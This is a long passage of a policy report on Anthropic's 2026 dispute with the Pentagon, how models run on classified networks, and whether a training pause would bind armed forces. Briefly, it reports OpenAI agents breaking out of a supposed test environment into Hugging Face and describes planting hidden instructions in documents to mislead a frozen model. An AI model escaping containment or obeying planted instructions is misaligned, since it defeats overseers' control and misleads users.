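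Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon made public how the company's models reach the military. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic made a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers and gave it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested the model's security and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, comparing its answers with those of people and baseline models. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the tests. Each new model must pass these tests before Pentagon staff can use it.

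A copy of the weights is then stored inside the network, on computers controlled by the government, a contractor or a cloud company. Anthropic keeps its own copy but can't see the department's prompts, change the installed weights or switch the model off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in saying it. But the government offered no evidence to contradict him, and it dropped its March claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation.

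A supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon therefore can't remove its model from a classified network by technical means. It could sue over a breach of its terms, stop helping, or refuse to deliver the next version. It could also tamper with the next version before delivering it, and the government eventually based its case on this risk. Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, so the developer has to train a new model and replace the old one completely.

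A supplier has far more control over its ordinary commercial service. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. When Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic in February 2026, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Those two agencies ended their own access, but a company could cut off a customer just as fast.

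### The 30-day target

The AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued on 9 January 2026 sets a deadline for new models under the heading "AI model parity". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the department's chief AI office must arrange deliveries with suppliers so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International notes that the strategy makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for models. The deadline is therefore a condition for suppliers and does not oblige any commander to use a new model by day 30.

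The reasoning is that AI models become outdated quickly. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the argument that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". A development pause would force the department to use models that old, though everyone else bound by the pause would have to do the same.

A company that paused alone would not break the rule, because its existing model would still be its latest, but it would probably lose the next contract to a competitor with a newer model. The target gives suppliers another reason not to pause first.

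The strategy also required the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic would not accept this clause without exceptions.

### Two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop

According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its other customers, and by January 2026 these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

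In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them.

Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the first objection but would strengthen the second.

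The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said he wanted to use AI without having to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a drone swarm, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone them in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its terms of use.

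If the law really did prohibit everything Anthropic was worried about, the two restrictions would have limited the Pentagon very little. The dispute makes more sense as one about who gets to set such restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto.

At the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential. As Lin pointed out, the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was vital.

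Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation, which is normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, although the government later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban.

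### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. A list of any exemptions would be the best guide to what only Anthropic's Claude could do, but the Pentagon has not released one.

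The Pentagon already had possible replacements for Claude. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini ran on unclassified military systems, and xAI had just agreed to supply Grok for classified ones. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Halts Federal Use of Anthropic’s Claude* reported that officials still expected the change to be complicated and that sources doubted Grok was an equivalent substitute.

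On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (whose AI arm makes Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They include a chip maker, the largest cloud companies and model developers. The Pentagon has several suppliers for most of these technologies, so it could more easily manage without one of them in future.

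MeriTalk reported that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of the move, with what Michael called "minimal disruption". In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense and described in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

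In late August, Michael said the department had removed over 90% of Anthropic's software and would finish by the end of September. He explained that it had to go slowly because Anthropic's technology was built into complex systems (*Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена*, 2026). In September he confirmed that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). The rest was due to follow by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

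These two figures may not measure the same thing. A department could remove 90% of its installations and still run most of its work on the remaining 10%. Both figures come from Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the memo that justified its designation, so he had a strong reason to want the move to look smooth. The Pentagon has not published any comparison of staff performance before and after the move, so "minimal disruption" is hard to check.

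In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael's answer on 20 November was more guarded and left open the possibility of other uses. When CNBC asked if the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said "Not for sort of war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

It's also hard to keep a model out of such a large organisation. WIRED reported in October that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon system, where it ran for about two months. Accenture says independent investigators found the allegations without merit.

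### The National Security Agency and Mythos

Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, was much harder to give up. In April, weeks after the designation, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the department that had banned Anthropic.

*Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* says that the NSA used Mythos for cyber operations, and relays a report that the model got into most of the agency's own classified systems within hours. If that's true, it explains why the agency wanted the model, but the claim is second-hand and doesn't include the test conditions.

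Michael did not deny the government's interest in Mythos, which in May he called "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair vulnerabilities. Lin took the talks about Mythos as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic.

The Pentagon could replace Claude for summarising reports because several competitors were about as good at it. When one company is clearly ahead at an important task, an agency may keep using that company's model despite a public ban. An agency in that position depends on the newest models. During a development pause, it would keep the model it had but lose the chance of a better one.

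### Two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. On 26 March, in the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It did not want judges to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

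Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not such a risk. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

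The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law behind that designation also covers the risk that a supplier may "otherwise manipulate" software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient, even without malice, that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Almost any AI developer would meet that test, so the ruling gives the government strong leverage over suppliers who refuse its terms.

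On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts usually refuse such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant this one because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic was still excluded from Pentagon work.

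The rulings conflict on the law, but neither relies on Anthropic being able to access a model that is already running. Michael warned in his original memo that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found that an installed model is static, so it can't get worse by itself.

### What the dispute implies for a pause

The Pentagon lost one company's models while other companies kept improving theirs. In a development pause, the Pentagon would keep all the models it had, but none of them would improve. The work of moving from one model to another, which took up most of 2026, would therefore be unnecessary.

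If one company paused, the Pentagon could switch to a competitor, but it might not find that worthwhile. Anthropic is currently delaying its next model by at least six weeks, while changing suppliers took seven months or more. Switching would start to be worthwhile if a pause lasted a year or two.

If a national law stopped all American developers, the Pentagon could still switch from one American model to another, but not to a newer one. If an international agreement also bound China, the Pentagon would not have to worry about a better foreign model either. We can't predict from the Anthropic case how either pause would turn out, because the Pentagon never had to rely on the same models for several years while the world changed.

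The case does provide good evidence that a military can keep using installed models after a dispute with the company that made them. The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. The test was imperfect, since Amodei had offered to help with the transition and Hegseth had demanded up to six months of continued service. A company that refused all support might cause more trouble, especially if something broke. But a company could easily pause development and still support its existing models.

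### Europe and China

European armed forces that want the most capable models mostly have to buy them from American companies. They therefore also depend on the US government, whose export controls took two Anthropic models offline for weeks in 2026. European law is less of an obstacle than this dependence, because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes.

Open-weight models make a ministry less dependent on the company that built them. Their developers publish the weights, so a ministry can download them, run the model on its own classified network and fine-tune it on its own data. The developer cannot take back the downloaded copy or see what the ministry uses it for. The French company Mistral publishes some of its models this way. However, the best open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, and a ministry without a support contract needs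 its own engineers.

China's army has more secure access to models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a military unit can use one without signing a contract or asking permission. The state can also direct companies, so a Chinese developer would find it very hard to hold out for months over terms of use, as Anthropic did.

China is more vulnerable in chips. American export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best chips, and its own factories have struggled to make enough comparable ones. A pause in developing models would not relieve that shortage, but it might make it matter less, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

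## Would a pause legally bind armed forces and intelligence agencies?

A company that pauses on its own binds nobody else, so its military customers can still train models themselves or buy them from a competitor. A national law could bind the armed forces, depending on its wording. An international agreement would bind them unless it made an exception, because under international law a state is responsible for what its army and intelligence services do. No government has adopted either kind of pause, but existing AI rules and drafts for a pause give some idea of how each would apply to the military.

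### Military exclusions in existing AI law

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor building a targeting system for the French army is as exempt as the army itself.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, which would include much intelligence work, as long as they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, from March 2024, covers only systems "in the non-military domain". In December 2024 the Assembly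 passed a separate resolution on military AI, mainly to ask states for their views, but neither resolution is legally binding.

These exclusions exist partly because the organisations lack the power to make rules for armies. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its remit. EU legislators also argued in the AI Act's preamble that public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law includes the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. Political convenience probably played a part too, since governments find it easier to agree on AI rules that exempt their own armies.

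International law is a reasonable basis for exempting armed forces from rules about how AI is used. It is a weaker reason to exempt them from a pause, because the laws of war place almost no limits on how capable a model an army may train. Arms-control treaties are a closer precedent for a pause than AI law is, and they apply mainly to armed forces.

Civil rules still affect the military when it shares suppliers with civilian customers. The word "exclusively" in Article 2 means that the AI Act covers a system that a company sells to both banks and armies. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained a model and, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, to assess and reduce the serious risks it poses. A defence ministry that buys such a model gets one built under those rules.

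A cap on training would affect the military even more. The Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies that also have millions of civilian customers. If those companies could not lawfully train a better model, the Pentagon could not buy one from them. An exemption for armed forces would therefore help little unless it also covered companies that train models on their behalf, as the EU's exemption does.

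### "No person or entity"

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, states that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It doesn't specify whether a federal agency counts as an entity, and it mentions no exemption for defence.

American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in 2019 when it held that the US Postal Service was not a "person" who could use a new procedure for challenging patents. But the context of a law can overcome it. In 1937 the Court held that a wiretapping ban that began "no person" applied to federal agents. "Entity" is a broader word and could more easily include an agency, but a court would look first at any definition in the bill.

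The penalties suggest that the sponsors were thinking of companies. An entity that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which would be hard to apply to the Army. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the people who could go to prison include certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals. A general who ordered a forbidden training run would not clearly fall into either group. The sponsors also described the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs" when they announced it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. None of this exempts the military, but a government lawyer would certainly cite it to argue that the law does not apply to the armed forces.

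Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose, of up to 20 years, to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American nuclear law makes clear which government agencies it binds. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any "person" to make or possess an atomic weapon, and defines "person" to include government agencies other than the one that originally ran the weapons programme. A separate section authorises that programme. Congress could write a pause in the same way, explicitly binding every agency and then authorising whatever military work it chose.

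Enforcement would be awkward even if the bill did cover agencies. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. If the department gave the Pentagon such an order, one cabinet member would be commanding another, and the president would probably have to settle the dispute and could let the Pentagon keep its system.

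The bill would affect cyber operations in particular. Its sponsors' list of dangerous abilities to remove from models includes "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". A model that can break into a network with permission can also do it without permission, so developers can't remove one ability and leave the other. The National Security Agency adopted Anthropic's Mythos for its skill at finding flaws in software, which the model could lose. A defence exemption would have to let the agency use a version that nobody else may have.

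The permanent ban is less likely to affect models already in service. Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might cover some existing models. Their announcement of 23 September, according to the copy in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, under which the AI must exceed humans across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

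The bill is still in committee and faced "long odds" from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders intends to revive it in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Reintroducing the bill would be a chance to clarify whether it covers the armed forces.

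### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced another bill in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centres on utility bills and the environment. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The bill would not be a development pause as defined here, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

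The moratorium would probably cover the military. The bill makes no exception for defence or federal property. Under its main clause, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The clause does not name who must comply, so a court would not have to decide whether a word such as "person" includes the armed forces. The bill does not define "entity", though a clause on reporting mentions "government entities". The word matters mainly in the definition of a data centre, where it is used to group buildings on connected sites under the same ownership.

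On a plain reading, the bill would stop work on a Pentagon data centre as well as on one of Amazon's. The government could cite an old rule of interpretation that general words in a law don't take away the government's own rights unless Congress clearly meant them to. That argument might persuade a court, particularly if the site was important to a war.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the equipment for densely packed or liquid-cooled servers. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, 20 megawatts could power around 14,000. The definition includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones could be a forbidden upgrade. An agency could keep running its models but would struggle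 to add computing power for more users.

The bill would also cause problems for secret sites. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's energy use, water use and jobs, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. A foreign intelligence service could use the energy figures to estimate the NSA's computing power. The sponsors may not have thought about military sites. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, whereas the U.S. Congress' *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which is explicitly about the armed forces, went to the armed services committee.

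The bill would also affect allied armed forces, because it would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, again with no exception for defence. If Britain did not pass such laws, for example, its defence ministry could not buy American chips even for a military data centre.

### The draft international agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, would restrict governments as well as companies. They name secret state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the main threats to the agreement, so its purpose clearly covers an army's own training runs. Its limits on training include no exception for armed forces.

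The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limit post-training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1. Without the post-training limit, a country could keep making a model more capable even if it had already passed the 10^24 threshold.

The authorities that approve and monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP would answer to an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. If the US Army wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model on classified radar data, it would need permission from a body on which China had a seat, and inspectors would check that it used only approved training methods. The Pentagon would probably object to this oversight more than to the upper limit.

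The draft allows exemptions for safe AI with a specific application. Its examples include self-driving vehicles and medicine but not defence. Some military models could reasonably qualify. A model that predicts when a helicopter part will fail is as specialised as one that steers a car, and about as safe. A model that chooses targets may be just as specialised, but governments would find it much harder to agree that it was safe or benefited society.

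Intelligence agencies would also help enforce the agreement, for example by looking for hidden chips. This would add to their work while the agreement limited the models they could use to do it.

In the United States, a law that Congress passes to carry out an international agreement does not make an authorised intelligence activity illegal unless it specifically addresses that activity. This rule has been part of the National Security Act since 2000, and it protects both officials and contractors working under the government's direction. If Congress banned large training runs to comply with a pause agreement, the NSA could argue that training a model to sort intercepted messages was an intelligence activity and therefore still legal. The United States would be violating the agreement, even though NSA staff might not be breaking American law. Congress could prevent this by explicitly applying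 the ban to model training by intelligence agencies.

### NSPM-11 and limits on military use

American policy is currently to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders them to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". It also gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could bring in new models quickly from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

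NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum and guidance that had included a list of forbidden uses. It requires agencies to obey the Constitution and privacy law, and it holds commanders responsible for doing so. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. That criticism is hard to judge from the memorandum alone, because much of the detail is left to later policies and a classified annex.

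The memorandum does not mention a pause, but some of its provisions would matter during one. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that only delayed its next model would probably not violate these provisions, since its existing model would work as well as before. A company that withdrew a model from service, or insisted on being able to, would conflict with them and risk losing its contracts.

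A national pause would override NSPM-11, because agencies must carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law". The president can also withdraw it at any time. It directs officials to plan new high-security computing facilities for advanced AI, which the U.S. Senate bill would forbid anyone to build. The memorandum also allows agencies to develop their own models where commercial ones are unsuitable, a policy they could cite if companies stopped developing models.

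Congress has spent more time on how the military uses AI than on whether it should develop more capable models, both in debate over the 2026 defence bill and in separate proposals. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced one of these proposals in March, a few weeks after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), her bill would ban AI from controlling the launch of nuclear weapons and restrict its use to monitor people inside the United States. It would also prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight, unless the Secretary of Defense personally signed a waiver.

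Slotkin's bill would clearly bind the Pentagon, because it names it, but the Pentagon could comply fully and still train the largest model in the world. A development pause would stop that training but still allow the Pentagon to let an existing model control a weapon.

### The argument over a military exemption

The main argument for exempting the military is that its rivals might not pause, which was also Cameron Stanley's objection to slowing down alone. If American law stopped American developers while Chinese ones continued, China's army would eventually have better models. With an exemption, the Pentagon could try to keep up. This is a serious argument for an exemption in a national law, but a poor one for an exemption in an agreement with China, because that would let both armies race each other.

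Another argument is that an agency that had to describe its training runs to a regulator could reveal what intelligence it collects and how. In a national pause, Congress could deal with this by using inspectors with security clearances. The Pentagon's inspector general already examines secret AI projects, including Maven. This would be harder to solve in an international agreement, because some of the inspectors would work for a rival. Governments would need a way to confirm the size of a training run without seeing the data.

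Some supporters of a pause might accept a military exemption because they doubt that any government would agree to a pause without one. Companies do nearly all frontier training, so a law that stopped them and exempted the armed forces would at first stop most of it. But the Pentagon would become the only lawful American customer for a new frontier model, and developers with idle data centres and expensive researchers would have an obvious reason to seek military contracts. Under such a contract, a developer could use the same staff and data centres to train the model it would have trained anyway, and the law would have changed little except who owned the model.

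Congress could try to prevent this by allowing only government employees to do exempt work, or by applying a compute threshold to military training too. The first rule would deny the Pentagon most of the people who know how to train such models. The second would work better, but the more effective it was, the less the exemption would help the Pentagon keep up with China.

People who want a pause because they fear losing control of AI have a more basic objection to the exemption: a dangerous model is dangerous whoever owns it. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. A defender of the exemption could reply that military networks are cut off from the internet and their staff are vetted. These precautions would help, but OpenAI also thought its agents were confined to a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. A military model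 is also more likely than a civilian one to have access to weapons.

A military exemption would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues worry that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence could become impossible to remove from power. If only the armed forces could develop advanced AI, that control would go to the head of government and a few senior officers. Someone who supports a pause mainly to prevent this might prefer no pause to one with a military exemption.

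A broad exemption would probably defeat the purpose of an international agreement. The Chinese state can direct its companies, so it could quickly turn any of its developers into a military contractor, and American officials would assume that it had. Chinese officials would assume the same of OpenAI and Google, which already supply the Pentagon. Each government would then have a reason to use its own exemption as fully as it could.

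Many military uses of machine learning don't require a military exemption. Models that recognise vehicles, guide drones or predict breakdowns are specialised, and many are small. A law could allow training runs below a certain size, or for certain narrow purposes, whether a hospital or an army carried them out. The US and China could accept such a rule more easily than a blanket military exemption, because it would not allow either army to train a frontier model.

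This would not satisfy an agency that wants better general models for cyber operations. An exemption for such models would be especially hard to keep narrow, because a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws is usually good at writing software too. The agency could use it to help develop the next model.

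## Would systems already in service keep working and improving?

Most military AI systems would keep working through a company pause, a national halt to training or an international one, because a finished model can run without further training. After three years on a classified network, a language model has the same weights as on its first day and answers the same questions equally well. But by then staff would be asking new questions about an enemy that had changed its methods, and the chips running the model would be three years older.

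Armed forces are used to models that don't change. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older, specialised systems do one task and stay fixed, so testers could check a system once and staff could then use it indefinitely. This approach stopped working with general models because developers keep replacing them. It would work again during a development pause, at least for a while.

### What would wear out

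The software around a model needs security fixes whether or not the model changes. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool common in web software. An attacker could run their own code on an affected system by sending it malicious data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was dangerous, but its developers had not released a new version. An agency with a frozen model would still have to install fixes for flaws like this one, and it could do so under any kind of pause because repairing a compression tool doesn't involve training a model.

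Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to repair. An enemy might plant a document with a hidden instruction, for example to leave a certain name out of any summary. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) describes frontier models as brittle when someone is trying to fool them, and warns that agents which read untrusted material and can act on it give adversaries new ways to attack. A trick that works once on a frozen model will keep working until someone retrains the model or filters its inputs. During a long pause, attackers would have years to find such tricks, and if the weights were public, they could practise on their own copy.

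Suppliers would have reason to keep supporting old models, because they would have nothing newer to sell. A long national or international pause might still weaken suppliers, since developers raise money partly on the promise of better models. If one went bankrupt, its military customers would still have working weights but no supplier to support them. This is speculation, because no pause has lasted long enough to test it.

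The model's information would also go out of date. A model frozen in December 2026 has no information about who won an election in 2028. Giving it recent documents to consult works well for facts that someone has written down, such as the name of a new defence minister. It works less well when the model has to detect that something is new. For example, the model may treat the name of an unfamiliar drone as a spelling mistake and "correct" it.

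Chips also fail. If an agency had 1,000 chips, lost 5% of them each year and couldn't buy more, it would have 774 after five years. A halt to training would probably make replacements easier to get, because developers would need fewer chips. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would make replacements harder to install if the new racks counted as an upgrade.

An enemy that changes its behaviour could do more damage than any of this. In the earlier example, a model searched 100,000 vehicles, found 90 of the 100 missile launchers and raised 999 false alarms. If the enemy started covering its launchers with netting that was not in the training images, the model might find only 60. Analysts would then miss 40 launchers instead of 10, and only about one detection in eighteen would be real. They might not notice for weeks, because the software can't list the launchers it has missed.

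Language models have the same problem, though less obviously. An enemy that guessed a model was ranking its intercepted messages could write its orders to read like small talk. Agencies publish almost nothing about how quickly their models lose accuracy, so outsiders can't say whether a frozen model would remain useful for two years or ten. A small amount of retraining usually fixes a detector, as it did when Maven was adapted to snow overnight.

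### What could still get better

Much of what makes a military AI system useful lies outside the base model. ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built for the Pentagon, lets staff upload files, organise projects and set up custom assistants. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more features will follow. The government version of Grok lets users save procedures as "playbooks" for others to reuse. Suppliers could keep adding features like these for years without changing the models' weights.

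The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would still allow most improvements to systems already in service. It restricts methods of creating frontier models, but not methods that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. An army could therefore probably write clearer instructions, give the model better documents to consult or connect it to a supply database without needing permission. In logistics, these changes might matter more than a new model, because the Pentagon itself complains that its supply data are not connected.

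Staff would also have time to learn one model's faults. The Pentagon's 30-day target leaves testers little time, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators come to distrust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. They add that the Pentagon went from one approved AI supplier on its most secret networks to eight without expanding its testing capacity to match. If the model were frozen, testers could spend a year evaluating it thoroughly and the results would still apply when they finished, whereas at present the next model would have replaced it by then.

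If a national law capped only the size of training runs, armed forces could also buy better small models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would produce a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP now, which is more than twice the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1.

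### How much fine-tuning fits under a threshold

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where the parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce the model's guess, then about twice as much work to calculate how to adjust the weights, for a total of six operations per weight.

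A signals-intelligence agency might want to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on 1 billion tokens of its own reports, or around 750,000 reports of 1,000 words each.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a twenty-fourth of the draft agreement's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody needs approval. Sixteen H100s could finish the update in about 15 hours. If the agency repeated it every month and inspectors counted a year's updates as one run, the total would be 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the threshold.

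The agency would need about 24 billion tokens, or 18 million such reports, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and about 240 billion tokens to reach 10^23, the draft's limit for post-training older models. Few agencies have that much text worth training on, though one that records telephone calls might.

Object detectors also need little computing. Facebook's AI researchers reported in 2020 that DETR, a detector for ordinary photographs, took three days to train on 16 Nvidia V100 chips. At the chips' top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second each, that is at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. A detector for satellite images might well need more, but it could use 19 times as much and still need no approval. Scher and colleagues also say that their definition of AI should not cover "obviously-safe" software such as image recognition. Governments might disagree about whether software that recognises missile launchers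 belongs in that category.

The agency could train the largest models much less before reaching the limits. Training a model with a trillion weights would reach the lower threshold after 1.7 billion tokens and the post-training limit after 17 billion. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance even faster, because the model has to write thousands of attempts as well as learn from them.

An agency that stayed under these thresholds would still be subject to the agreement. The draft limits chips outside monitored buildings to 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, even if the chips are never used for training.

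A small headquarters could run the 70-billion-weight model without inspection, because at two bytes per weight the model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. Maven is used too heavily to avoid inspection. During the war with Iran, it reached about 20 billion tokens in a day. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 70-billion-weight model would need 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP for that day's work. That would take about 65 H100s running day and night at half their top speed, or four times the number allowed without inspection. A real system would need more because demand comes in peaks. The Pentagon could lawfully fine-tune Maven's language model every month, but it would still have to let inspectors into the data centre that ran the model.

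### How much capability is still unused

Armed forces have not yet made full use of the models that exist. They often take several years to bring a newly released model into regular use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but most Pentagon staff did not get a general model of their own until GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. Maven had 20,000 users eight years after it began.

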